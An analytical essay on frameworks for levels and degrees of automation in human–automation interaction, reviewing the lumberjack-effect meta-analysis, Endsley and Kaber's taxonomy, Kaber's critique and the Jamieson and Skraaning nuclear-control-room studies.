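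European air traffic control still largely matches the 1998 recommendations. According to the *European ATM Master Plan* (2025) from SESAR JU, the partnership that runs the SESAR programme, automation of information acquisition and analysis is already widespread. Controllers get limited help from tools that detect and resolve conflicts. They give most instructions by voice, and pilots cannot load the electronic ones directly into the aircraft's systems. This is level 0 on the plan's own scale from 0 to 4, and SESAR JU expects Europe to still be at that level in 2030.

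The target for 2035 is level 2, at which the computer proposes the best solution, the controller approves it or comes up with another, and the computer carries it out. This stays within the 1998 limit on decisions, since the computer still only suggests what to do. But it goes against the advice on action where the panel considered manual action most important. The controller's approval would have to provide all the review that speaking the instruction used to encourage.

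By 2045, SESAR JU wants some phases of flight to reach level 4, at which the computer makes all the decisions within a predefined scope and carries them out silently. This exceeds the bound for risky decisions, unless planners can show that everything within the scope is low-risk. The goal may still be consistent with the procedure in the 2000 paper, because better reliability or new evidence about controllers could justify a higher bound. *Automation roadmap*, the web version of the plan, says that the automation should eventually manage both normal and abnormal situations in those phases, which would reduce the need for people to intervene.

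It would not remove that need, because the computer is to prompt a controller to supervise when a situation falls outside the predefined scope. The controller would then be responsible for traffic too complex for the automation, possibly after the computer has handled everything else for a long time. For risky tasks, the National Research Council panel required that any automation above the level of suggesting an option be designed to prevent the loss of vigilance, awareness and skill, and to let people recover from a failure.

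## The case for one ordering, the degree of automation

A profile of four levels describes a system in some detail, but it doesn't show which of two systems is more automated. Researchers need such a ranking to test whether more automation makes people worse at coping with failures. In 2010, Christopher Wickens and four colleagues proposed ranking systems by their degree of automation. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) quote the definition in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. The degree rises with either "higher levels within a stage" or the inclusion of later stages.

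Manzey and his co-authors illustrate the degree of automation with alarms. A master alarm signals only that something is wrong. An alarm that identifies the particular problem has a higher degree of automation, because it does more of the analysis. A system that also recommends a response has a higher degree still, because it reaches the next stage. Most people would rank these three the same way without any theory.

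Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey made the fullest case for the idea in 2014. They used it in a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies. The claim that more automation helps routine work and hurts recovery now rests largely on their results.

### What a single ordering is for

By then, experimenters had compared different amounts of automation in flying, air traffic control, process control and other tasks, and their results conflicted. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) found that a more automated aid improved pilots' performance more when it was right and worsened it more when it was wrong. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) did not find this trade-off. Endsley and Kiris (1995) suggested that a medium level was best for keeping people aware of the situation and able to take over. Most of the experiments were too small to settle the question on their own.

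Combining the experiments is difficult because they have no common unit of automation. Nobody can say whether an aid that warns pilots about ice on the wings is more or less automated than one that diagnoses faults in a chemical plant. But a meta-analysis only requires ranking the aids within each experiment by how automated they are, then checking whether performance rose or fell as automation increased.

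The best argument for the degree of automation is that Onnasch and colleagues claim only an ordinal ranking of the systems within each experiment, not a universal scale that places every system. They add that experimenters already made such rankings, openly or not, whenever they described one condition as having "more automation". The postulates state the rule these experimenters seem to have followed.

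A ranking also helps designers decide how much to automate, since the right amount depends on how the benefits and drawbacks change as automation increases. Suppose a more automated aid saves an operator ten seconds on each routine fault but adds five minutes whenever it breaks down. If it breaks down once in 100 faults, the operator saves 990 seconds and loses 300, but if it breaks down ten times, the operator saves 900 and loses 3,000. To make this calculation for a real system, a designer needs to know how routine performance and recovery each vary with the degree of automation, which requires ranking the designs by degree.

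### Three postulates and four comparisons

Onnasch and colleagues base the ordering on three postulates, which apply when everything else about the systems is equal:

1. A higher level of automation is more automation.
2. A later stage of automation is more automation.
3. As a consequence, higher levels combined with a greater number of automated stages are more automation.

These postulates allow a ranking by dominance, in which one system outranks another if it is ahead on at least one of these counts and behind on none.

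Wickens (2021), in the talk *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, illustrates this with aids for avoiding aircraft collisions. To help pilots assess the situation, a low-level aid displays all nearby aircraft, while a high-level one displays only those most likely to be a threat. To help them decide, a low-level aid offers possible manoeuvres, such as climbing or turning left, while a high-level one selects one, announces it ("climb"), and may carry it out. Pairing these four aids gives an example of each comparison that Onnasch and colleagues distinguish.

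1. *Different levels at the same stage.* One aid offers the pilot a climb or a left turn, and another commands a climb. The command is more automation.
2. *Different stages at the same level.* One aid displays all the traffic, and another offers possible manoeuvres. Both work at a low level, but offering manoeuvres is more automation because it comes at a later stage.
3. *A later stage and a higher level together.* One aid displays all the traffic, and another commands a climb. The command is ahead on both counts.
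4. *A higher level at an earlier stage against a lower level at a later one.* One aid displays only the most threatening aircraft, and another offers a choice of manoeuvres. The postulates give no answer.

Settling the last comparison would require knowing how much a difference in level counts relative to a difference in stage. Suppose a high level counts for two points and a low level for one, and that points at the decision stage are worth *w* times as much as points at the assessment stage. The aid that filters the traffic then scores 2, and the aid that offers manoeuvres scores *w*. The second aid is more automated than the first if *w* is 3 and less automated if *w* is 1.5, but the postulates don't fix *w*. Onnasch and colleagues write that an answer would need an interval or ratio scale, on which distances between levels are meaningful, and that they have no confidence that anyone has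 built one or could.

They call this case a confound and leave it unranked. This did not affect their meta-analysis, because none of the 18 experiments contained such a comparison, but a designer may well have to choose between an excellent display and a modest decision aid.

Comparing automation across stages also needs care, since a "low" level of assessment and a "low" level of decision-making are not obviously the same amount of automation. The comparison is safest when the more automated system keeps everything the other one has. For example, an aid that displays the traffic and also suggests manoeuvres does everything a plain display does and more. According to Onnasch and colleagues, systems in the research literature are usually like this. If a designer removed the display and left only the suggested manoeuvres, the claim that automation had increased would depend entirely on the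 postulate that later stages count for more.

### From 18 experiments to one correlation

Onnasch and her coauthors searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 on, and asked colleagues for unpublished reports. They included a study if it compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure, which left 18 studies.

One researcher ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, and two others checked the rankings. Fully manual work always ranked 0, the least automated system 1, and so on. They then ranked the same conditions by how well people performed. If two conditions differed significantly (p < .05), the better one received the higher rank; otherwise they tied.

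The statistic that compares the two rankings is *Kendall's tau*. It takes every possible pair of conditions and checks whether the more automated one also had the better result. In the version that corrects for ties, which the published values imply, the formula for an experiment with no ties in its degrees of automation is:

τ = (C − D) / √(P × (P − T))

Here P is the number of pairs, C the number in which performance rises with automation, D the number in which it falls, and T the number in which it stays the same.

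Suppose an experiment compares steering a robotic arm by hand, steering it with a guidance line on the screen, and letting an autopilot steer it. These three conditions form three pairs to compare.

- If the autopilot beats the guidance line and the line beats steering by hand, all three pairs agree and τ = 3/3 = 1.
- If both aids beat steering by hand but do not differ significantly from each other, two pairs agree and one ties, so τ = 2/√(3 × 2) ≈ .82.
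- If the guidance line gives the best result, the autopilot comes second and steering by hand comes last, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 ≈ .33.

A tau of −1 would mean that performance fell at every step.

Tau measures how consistently performance follows the order and ignores the size of the differences. An aid that saves half a second counts as much as one that halves the number of errors, if both differences are significant. Onnasch and colleagues would have had to exclude many studies if they had required effect sizes, because the original papers rarely reported them. The test statistics the papers did report could not show whether performance followed the order of the conditions.

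Onnasch and colleagues' rule for ties can hide real differences, because a small experiment can easily miss a difference and the rule then records the conditions as equal. They acknowledge that they may have underestimated the trends for this reason. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether the ranking method can support any conclusions about performance, workload or situation awareness, but they do not explain why.

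The last step was to average the taus for each outcome and use a t test to see whether the average differed from zero. The average is unweighted, so an experiment with few participants counts as much as one with many. The tests were one-tailed, meaning that they looked for an effect only in the predicted direction. This halves the p-value of any result in that direction compared with an ordinary two-tailed test. One-tailed tests are defensible here because the predictions were well known in advance, but the choice matters because several of the results are close to the threshold for significance.

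### Better routine work, worse recovery

The averages for the four main outcomes were all in the predicted direction. More automation was associated with better routine performance, lighter workload, poorer situation awareness and poorer performance after the automation broke down.

| Outcome | Studies | Average tau | As predicted | Little or no relation | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
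| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −.24 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. A tree's height stands for the degree of automation. A higher degree is better while the automation works, but the person who has relied on it has more to lose when it fails. Researchers had already applied the image to reliability, since people also tend to cope worse with the failure of a machine that almost never fails.

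The result for routine performance has by far the strongest statistical support (p = .0005). It is also the least surprising, because engineers seldom add automation that they expect to worsen performance.

Only half of the experiments provide evidence on recovery. The average of −.34 is significant on a one-tailed test (p = .03), but a two-tailed test would give about .06. The comparison within experiments is more persuasive. In all but one of the studies with values for both outcomes, automation had a more favourable relation with routine performance than with return-to-manual performance. Metzger and Parasuraman, the exception, found no relation with either. Each study used the same task and systems for both outcomes, so differences between laboratories cannot explain the gap.

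The finding on situation awareness is weaker. Its p value of .049 is just under the conventional limit of .05, and Onnasch and colleagues advise caution because of the low statistical power. Their measure of awareness also counts mistakes such as following bad advice. These mistakes are themselves poor responses to a failure, so the measure partly overlaps with the outcome that a loss of awareness is supposed to explain. In his 2021 talk, Wickens called the effect weak though significant, and pointed out that a correlation between losing awareness and failing to recover does not show that one causes the other.

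The workload finding is the least secure of the four. In two experiments people reported a clearly heavier workload with more automation (taus of +.80 and +.91), possibly because supervising the machine added work. Onnasch and colleagues describe the average as a weak trend and report a p value of .056. Even this seems too favourable, because their t value of −1.284 corresponds to a one-tailed p of about .11 for 12 studies and does not reach the critical value of −1.363 printed in the same column.

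Their other measure of workload was performance on a secondary task, which should improve if automation frees attention. The text gives the average tau as +.03, but the table gives .291. The table must be right, because three of the eight studies had taus of about .7 to .9 and the other five had zero, which averages .29. An average of +.03 would suggest that automation freed almost no attention, which would be puzzling because the result was significant.

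### The critical boundary

Onnasch and colleagues then looked for features that might explain why the trade-off was much stronger in some experiments than in others. The number of tasks people did at once, their expertise and the quality of the displays made no apparent difference, although with so few experiments only a large effect would have been visible.

The kind of help the automation gave did seem to matter. Six experiments compared automation that only helps people understand the situation with automation that helps them choose or carry out an action. In these six, the average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, compared with +.51 and −.34 in the full set. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once automation crosses a critical boundary between information analysis and action selection.

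They explain this by the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember something better if they produced it themselves. An operator who has to choose each response must think about the state of the system, and so will remember more of it when the automation stops than one who receives a ready-made response and can skip that thinking. Similarly, a passenger who has been driven along a route ten times often cannot drive it alone.

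Only two of the six experiments cited for the figure of −.90 appear to have a return-to-manual value in the paper's table: one by Manzey and colleagues, at −.816, and one that Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey published in 2011, at −1. These average −.91, close to the reported figure. Jamieson and Skraaning reprint the rows for two of the other experiments, by Sarter and Schroeder and by Cummings and Mitchell, and the return-to-manual column is blank in both. The remaining two, by Crocoll and Coury and by Rovira and colleagues, have values that fit only in other columns. This reading of the table also reproduces the overall average of −.34 for nine studies.

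Both experiments came from the same group in Berlin, and two of its members also co-wrote the meta-analysis. This is no reason to doubt either result. The correlation of −.90 is promising, but two studies from one laboratory are far from enough to establish a regularity. The figure for routine performance is also slightly off, since the six values in the table average about +.74, though if anything this difference strengthens the pattern.

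A more serious difficulty is where the drop occurs. Manzey and colleagues gave engineering students one of three aids for handling faults in a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. The first diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried out those actions once the student had confirmed them. The critical boundary lies between the diagnosis and the list of actions. But students had problems returning to manual control only with the aid that carried out the actions. A tau of −.816 fits this result, because three conditions produce that value when the two simpler aids tie and the most automated one is worst.

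So in one of the two experiments behind the −.90, the drop came one stage later than the boundary the experiment is meant to support. The students who received a list of recommended actions still had to perform them, which may have been enough to keep them in practice. If so, the important step for recovery is from doing the work to only approving it, and the National Research Council panel had also asked for caution at that step.

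The evidence for a boundary near action selection is stronger when automation gives wrong advice than when it breaks down completely. In Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, as Manzey and colleagues describe it, pilots did worse when either aid was wrong about the icing, and the harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response than with the one that only identified the kind of ice. Rovira and colleagues found that wrong advice harmed military command decisions most when the aid recommended a single best option. Neither finding is part of the −.90, because Onnasch and colleagues reserved the return-to-manual measure for complete breakdowns.

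### What the ranking cannot show

Onnasch and colleagues say that their results "fairly conclusively" confirm the lumberjack effect, but they acknowledge the limits of their method. There were few experiments, and ranks cannot be used to measure the size of an effect, settle trade-offs between stages and levels, or determine the shape of the relationship. That shape may matter most to designers.

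Suppose four systems, from least to most automated, produce recovery scores of 90, 67, 43 and 20. Another four produce 90, 89, 88 and 20. If all the differences are significant, tau is −1 for both sets. In the first set, every increase in automation lowers recovery substantially. In the second, a designer can automate up to the third system with almost no loss of recovery, and should stop there. When Onnasch and colleagues introduced their hypothesis, they drew a curve of the second kind to show that a flat stretch would allow a firm recommendation.

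In their discussion they lean towards the first kind. They write that each increase in the degree of automation seems to raise the risk of poor recovery and that no degree offers benefits without drawbacks, so they reject the simple advice that medium automation is best. Yet they also recommend keeping people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery is a serious concern, which makes most sense if the risk rises sharply at that point. The two views are compatible if the risk rises slowly at first and then steeply, but an average of rank correlations cannot show whether it does.

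Another limit was that all but four of the experiments used students as participants. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 reply to critics, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues concede that the lack of real operators in complex settings was an obvious drawback, and say that whether the effect applies there remains an open question. They defend the laboratory finding and insist that a proper test must compare performance while the automation works with performance when that same automation fails. By that standard, a fault in the plant does not count if the aid for handling it keeps working, because a better aid should then improve the operator's response.

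### Evidence since 2014

Later meta-analyses have mostly addressed related but different questions. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled studies of partial automation in cars. *Teaming With Technology* compares automation whose level changes during a task with fixed-level automation or manual work. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) covers 87 studies and reports a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. This supports one part of the lumberjack account, that people who understand the situation do better, but does not establish whether a higher degree of automation makes them lose that understanding.

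Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They took their predictions from the 2014 meta-analysis and tested 204 students in simulated air traffic control, far more than most earlier experiments had. Half the students used an aid that highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left them to judge whether the aircraft would come too close. The other half used an aid that prevented conflicts itself by sending one of the aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both aids missed the same six of 30 conflicts, which the students then had to find and resolve.

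Students with the more automated aid took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed. The difference was a little under half a standard deviation (d = .46), so the two groups overlapped a great deal. They did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved. Workload was somewhat lower with the more automated aid, but not significantly (p = .08).

This is good evidence for part of the lumberjack effect. The extra 12 seconds would matter if two aircraft were already close, but not if they were still several minutes apart. The study does not test the whole trade-off, because Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness or how well students detected conflicts while the aids were working. It also cannot show where the critical boundary lies, because the two aids differ by more than one stage. One only directs attention and the other decides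 and acts, so either step could have caused the delay.

Real systems often have aids at several stages. If more automated stages make more automation, as the postulate holds, the lumberjack effect seems to imply that adding another aid will make failures harder to handle. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), an experimental paper, suggests that this depends on which aid fails, even though the degree of automation is the same in either case. Providing both a lower-degree aid that highlighted conflicts and a higher-degree aid could help people if only the higher-degree one failed, since the highlighting could still direct their attention to the conflict. If the highlighting failed too, people did worse at detecting the failure, apparently because they had relied on it to show them where to look.

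## The case for keeping the taxonomies but refining them

Two systems with the same degree of automation can put people in quite different situations when something fails, because the ranking omits details such as which aid has failed. Reformers accept that the present levels often predict human performance badly, but they would rather add more of these details to the taxonomies than start again.

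### Ten levels from four functions

Mica Endsley, an engineer who specialises in situation awareness, and David Kaber made an early attempt to refine the taxonomies in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They wanted one taxonomy for air traffic control, piloting, advanced manufacturing and teleoperation. In all of these fields, people have several goals, little time, and more tasks than they can easily attend to.

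The taxonomy has four functions, each of which can be performed by a person, a computer or both. In ambulance dispatch, *monitoring* means keeping track of the calls and the ambulances, and *generating* means working out which ambulances could go where. *Selecting* means choosing one of these options, and *implementing* means sending the crew its instructions.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
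|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
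| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

At level 3, for example, the dispatcher makes all the decisions and the computer sends them out. At level 7 the dispatcher still decides, but only among options the computer produces.

Sheridan and Verplank's scale also has ten levels running from manual to automatic, but it is built from different parts.

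| | 1978 scale | Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Getting options, selecting, approving, starting, telling | Monitoring, generating, selecting, implementing |
| Who can perform each one | Person or computer | Person, computer or both |
| Approving and telling | Separate functions | Not listed |
| Intended use | Teleoperation | Several kinds of complex, time-pressured work |

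The newer taxonomy covers monitoring, which the older scale barely mentions, and it allows for a human and a machine working on a function together. But it loses some information about who makes the final decision. An ambulance that leaves only when the dispatcher approves and one that leaves unless the dispatcher objects within ten seconds could have the same entry in all four columns.

Four functions with three possible entries each allow 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and the taxonomy includes ten of them. Moving up a level does not always give the computer a larger role in every function. From level 3 to level 4, the computer gains a share in generating options but goes from implementing them alone to sharing that work with the human.

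### Testing all ten levels

Kaber and Endsley tried out the taxonomy on 30 students. Coloured boxes of different sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds, and the students had to eliminate them before they arrived. The students received rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for missing them. There were always too many boxes to eliminate, so the students needed a strategy.

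Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation handed over control three times, at random moments, and the student worked by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times and asked the student what was happening, what it meant and what would come next.

No level was best on every measure. Students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where the computer helped carry out their decisions but not make them. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer generated options together. However, they missed the fewest boxes at levels 7 and 8, where the computer did some or all of the generating. After a failure, they did worst if they had been working at level 3 or 8.

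Of the measures of situation awareness, only students' understanding of the situation differed significantly between levels. It was better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer made the selection or shared in it. This is the most surprising result, because it conflicts with the lumberjack effect, in which more automation weakens awareness. Kaber and Endsley attribute it to students having more time to look at the boxes when they did not have to choose a strategy. With 30 students and ten levels, the experiment could easily have missed smaller differences.

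Level 8 was therefore among the best levels for avoiding missed boxes and for understanding, but among the worst for recovery. Nobody could have predicted this from a single number for the amount of automation, and knowing which function the computer performed helps more. For example, a designer worried about failures has a reason to prefer level 2 to level 3. Both raised the number of boxes that students dealt with, but level 2 kept students involved in carrying out their decisions.

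Even the four functions may not be detailed enough, because the taxonomy has no column for queueing tasks in advance. According to Kaber and Endsley, levels 3 and 8 both had students line up targets for the computer to process later. A dispatcher who has queued the next six ambulances may be thinking about the seventh when the system fails.

Endsley and Kaber (1999) give a broader explanation, that recovery suffers when automation removes the operator from implementing. The two explanations lead to different predictions about level 9, where the computer does the implementing but the person has nothing to queue. People should recover badly from level 9 too if the cause is losing touch with the actions, but better than at level 3 if the cause is queueing.

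The taxonomy has also helped researchers think up designs. For a NASA project described in Mississippi State University and SA Technologies' *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, Kaber, Endsley and their colleagues sorted the automatic flight modes of the MD-11 airliner into the ten levels. They studied the pilots' manual, visited an airline's simulators and talked to experienced pilots. Most modes were at low levels and often only helped pilots carry out their decisions. To study the higher levels, the team had to imagine a computer that could write flight plans, judge their safety and efficiency, and choose the best. The team used the empty levels to decide what to build in their simulator, but this didn't establish whether such a system should be put in an aircraft.

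### Kaber's second thoughts

Almost 20 years later, Kaber's *Issues in Human-Automation Interaction Modeling* examined the assumptions behind such frameworks. In 2018, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* built a special issue around the paper and invited other specialists to respond, including Sheridan, Wickens and Endsley.

The most important presumption is that people respond predictably to a given level of automation. If they did, a designer could look up a level's effects on performance, workload and awareness. But single experiments have produced conflicting trends. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber thinks the results probably depend on things like teamwork and trust as well as on how people process information. He also wants researchers to move from artificial laboratory situations to the problems that designers face.

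This would explain how two sound experiments could disagree. Suppose two ambulance services install the same level 5 system. Dispatchers at the first trust the computer and take its first suggestion, while those at the second have seen it send ambulances into a closed tunnel and check every route. The allocation of functions is identical, but the first group will probably work faster on a normal day and take longer to notice a bad suggestion.

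Kaber's paper also covers objections in principle. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists three: that designers should never use some of the levels, that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they address the wrong design question. More detailed levels could answer the first objection if the details showed which levels were dangerous, but they would do little to answer the other two.

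His remedy is to make the levels descriptive. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), Kaber explains that designers need accounts of how people respond to each level, in normal conditions and when something goes wrong. His worked example was a more detailed version of the car industry's levels. For the ambulance service, a descriptive level might add to "the person selects" that dispatchers stop comparing options once they have more than eight calls waiting, and that they need 40 seconds to take over after a failure.

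Kaber argues against discarding levels in the meantime because they are handy and human factors researchers have nothing better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning, who would consider discarding them, reply that a model with poor predictive value is not very handy. This is a good objection to using levels to forecast how long a dispatcher will take to recover, but a weaker one to using them to list the possible designs, as the MD-11 team did, since a list can be useful without predicting anything.

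Kaber's 2019 proposals partly separate these uses. He would apply the original taxonomy early, when designers are considering which allocations are feasible, and the descriptive version later, with projections based on data from older systems or benchmarks. Once the system was operating, its results would go into the model for the next design. However, he would still have designers project outcomes from the original taxonomy at the first stage, when they have the least evidence.

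### Simpler and more elaborate models

Wickens replies that both simplifying and elaborating the degree-of-automation model can address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. In Kaber's summary, the changes are needed to account for discontinuities, or sudden jumps in how people respond as automation increases.

The degree of automation reduces a profile of four levels to one position in a ranking. That may be enough for a designer who only needs to know which of two prototypes is riskier. The most obvious refinement is to add the critical boundary that Wickens and his colleagues proposed in 2014, so that the model no longer implies that every step up adds about the same risk. The model could also make the effect depend on displays and training, which Wickens had raised as possible safeguards in 2013.

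These changes make the model easier to defend, but some also make it harder to refute. Its defenders can attribute poor recovery to the lumberjack effect, and good recovery to clear displays or a system below the boundary. To avoid this, researchers would have to specify beforehand what counts as a clear display and where the boundary lies.

In her slides *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley uses a scale with only five positions: fully manual, implementation aiding, decision aiding, supervisory control and full autonomy. The scale is now one design choice within a larger model of how people oversee autonomous systems, which also covers attention, engagement, trust and the information people receive. In her commentary in the special issue, as Kaber summarises it, she likewise defends levels as useful but asks for a model with a broader range of design factors.

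Another commentator, Catherine Burns, doubted that the levels approach was enough when systems develop so quickly. She proposed combining the degree of automation with cognitive work analysis, a method that starts from the demands and constraints of the work. For the ambulance service, this would mean studying what makes dispatching hard, such as uncertain addresses and crews near the end of their shifts, before deciding how much of it to automate.

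### What a few levels leave out

Kaber reports that Chris Miller, who designs systems for delegating tasks to automation, saw both a benefit and a drawback in dividing a complex relationship into levels. Discrete levels can isolate some causal links between features of automation and human performance, which is why experimenters like them. But they omit details that a designer needs, including the mental models that people and machines must share to negotiate who does what.

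Miller (2005) had already set out some of these details in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*. He called a framework of levels a "convenient parsing" of the many ways people and automation can interact. He then distinguished three ways a system can have more automation, using the example of an assistant who arranges a trip.

- *Abstraction* is how broad a task the assistant can take on. "Get me to Los Angeles on Monday" leaves more to the assistant than an instruction to book a non-stop flight through a particular website.
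- *Authority* is how far the assistant can go without asking. One assistant submits each booking for approval, and another hands over the tickets.
- *Aggregation* is how many resources the assistant controls. An assistant who can spend $5,000 has more freedom than one who needs permission for anything over $100.

In Miller's view, Sheridan's levels mainly describe authority, and the four stages add some information about the task, but only in coarse categories. He would replace the stages with a hierarchy of tasks. A designer would then record that the computer decides where to point the sensors and reports its decisions to the operator, instead of recording that the automation of information acquisition is "high".

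Miller's main example is a mission to photograph a target with a drone. The operator can give the computer a different degree of authority over each part of the mission. Miller lists seven degrees: *full*, *inform* (act and report), *override* (act unless stopped), *approval* (wait for permission), *recommend*, *monitor* (only offer criticism) and *none*. The computer might need approval to launch a drone, have full authority over the route, and only recommend how to take the photograph. It might also be free to use the company's own drone but need permission to borrow the battalion's.

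No single level describes this arrangement, and an average would be misleading. An operator told that the mission is "moderately automated" does not know whether the computer will request approval before launching. The full description is long, though, and four subtasks with seven possible degrees of authority each already allow 7⁴ = 2,401 combinations, without counting the resources. An experimenter can compare only a few of these and will need to group the rest, which brings back levels in some form.

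Miller still defines more automation as an increase in abstraction, aggregation or authority, but his scheme rules out treating the resulting label as a full description of how a person and a machine work together.

### Sheridan's comment

Sheridan was less hopeful than Kaber about what any refinement could achieve. In the passage that EE World quotes, he argued that a science of allocating functions between people and automation might be unattainable. He expected the design of large systems to remain a matter "mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

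He also thought that some levels were wrong for their setting. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, report that his main example was the categories the US road safety regulator had adopted for automated cars. A different set of levels might suit driving better, so this criticism is compatible with reform. But if he is right to doubt that there can be a science of allocation, then even with better levels a designer will have to watch people use prototypes to learn how they respond. The levels can still help the designer decide which prototypes to build.

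### Would finer levels predict better?

Adding detail to a taxonomy makes it easier to describe past results. But a taxonomy with a separate entry for every system ever tested would fit all of them perfectly and give no basis for predicting results with the next one. Jamieson and Skraaning fear that refinement leads towards such descriptions of unique situations.

The danger is real because data are scarce, a shortage that already limited the 2014 meta-analysis. Endsley and Kaber's functions allow 81 allocations. Adding two kinds of display and two amounts of training would make 324 cases, most of which nobody has studied. Researchers would have to fill the gaps by assuming that similar cases have similar effects, which is the kind of assumption Kaber wanted to question.

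Some evidence supports the other side. The 1999 article linked poor recovery to removing people from implementation. This fits the later life-support experiment by Manzey and his colleagues, in which people had trouble returning to manual control only after using the aid that carried out actions for them. The two experiments used different tasks and came from different laboratories. Still, this is only one match, it was noticed after both results were known, and both experiments tested students.

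For a fair test, researchers would have to publish their predictions first. They could build a descriptive model from some systems, use it to forecast how people will recover from failures in another, and compare its errors with those of the plain ranking. If the detailed model did no better, the extra detail would have been wasted. Kaber's plan to feed operating data into the next design could provide such tests with little extra work, if designers wrote down their forecasts before the new version went into service.

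The finer model would probably work best for successors to existing systems. An ambulance service that replaces its software keeps most of its dispatchers, procedures and kinds of emergency, so the old figure of 40 seconds to take over is a reasonable starting point. With an entirely new kind of system, nobody may have recorded the details that matter. Queueing might have gone unrecorded, for example, if Kaber and Endsley had looked only at their four functions.

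Some of the missing details also change while the level stays the same. Kaber warns that drivers who leave minor hazards to automation may lose the skill to handle moderate ones before engineers can automate those too. A driver could therefore recover well in the first month and poorly in the fifth year, with the same car at the same level. To capture that change, a refined taxonomy would have to add time spent with the automation as a separate variable, rather than split the level into three. Short laboratory sessions cannot supply the data for this variable. *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018), a commentary that supports Kaber, accordingly calls for field studies and large-scale data collection, as well as richer models and more complex experiments.

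## The case for replacing levels with coordination

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning have run realistic studies of automation for about 20 years, mostly in simulators of nuclear control rooms, and have become less confident in levels as a result. In their response to Kaber, they say that researchers should at least consider dropping the concept because it does not predict how skilled people perform in complex work. Other critics object that designers need to know how people and machines will coordinate, and that dividing the work between them does not settle this.

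### Four experiments without students

Jamieson and Skraaning picked out the four experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis that did not use students. Two studied military personnel, who planned routes for drones in Calhoun and colleagues (2009) and supervised several drones at once in Cummings and Mitchell (2007). Metzger and Parasuraman tested air traffic controllers, while Sarter and Schroeder tested airline pilots. Jamieson and Skraaning added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators.

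The values below are taus, as in the meta-analysis, so a positive value means the measure rose with automation. A dash means there is no value.

| Experiment | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Second task, routine | Self-rated workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues | −.82 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |
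| Metzger and Parasuraman | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder | +1 | – | – | – | – |
| Jamieson and Skraaning | 0 | – | – | 0 | +1 |

Only the airline pilots show the expected benefit in routine work, and Calhoun's participants did worse with more automation. The average tau for routine performance is .05 in the four older experiments and .66 in the other 12 experiments in the meta-analysis that measured it. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the model would presumably predict better if researchers left these four out and kept to tasks that students can learn in a few hours. They accept that it may give useful predictions for such simple work.

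The table has much less data on recovery, the half of the trade-off that matters more for safety. Only Metzger and Parasuraman measured return-to-manual performance. Their experiment also supplies six of the four older experiments' 12 values. One of the six, a 0 for the second task after a failure, is missing from the table above. The zeros may also hide real differences because of the meta-analysis's rule for ties.

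Some participants were not experts at the task either. Calhoun's military personnel were new to it, and Cummings and Mitchell used a futuristic scenario that only partly matched what their participants knew. Only two experiments had professionals do something close to their own jobs. One found a clear benefit in routine work, and the other found no effects.

Defenders of the lumberjack effect can reply that expertise made no apparent difference in the meta-analysis, but four experiments are too few to settle whether it matters. The gap between .05 and .66 is a reason to doubt that laboratory results carry over, though it is not a reliable estimate because two of the four values are near opposite ends of the scale.

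### The nuclear experiments

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. Contrary to the lumberjack model, situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. They also did not find the effects the model predicts on workload or on performance when something failed.

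The automation was a computerised procedure system that helped operators test the plant's pressure relief system. Crews worked with it at three degrees of automation, and also without it. The failure was a valve that did not close, while the procedure system itself kept working. Wickens and colleagues consider this the study's main flaw.

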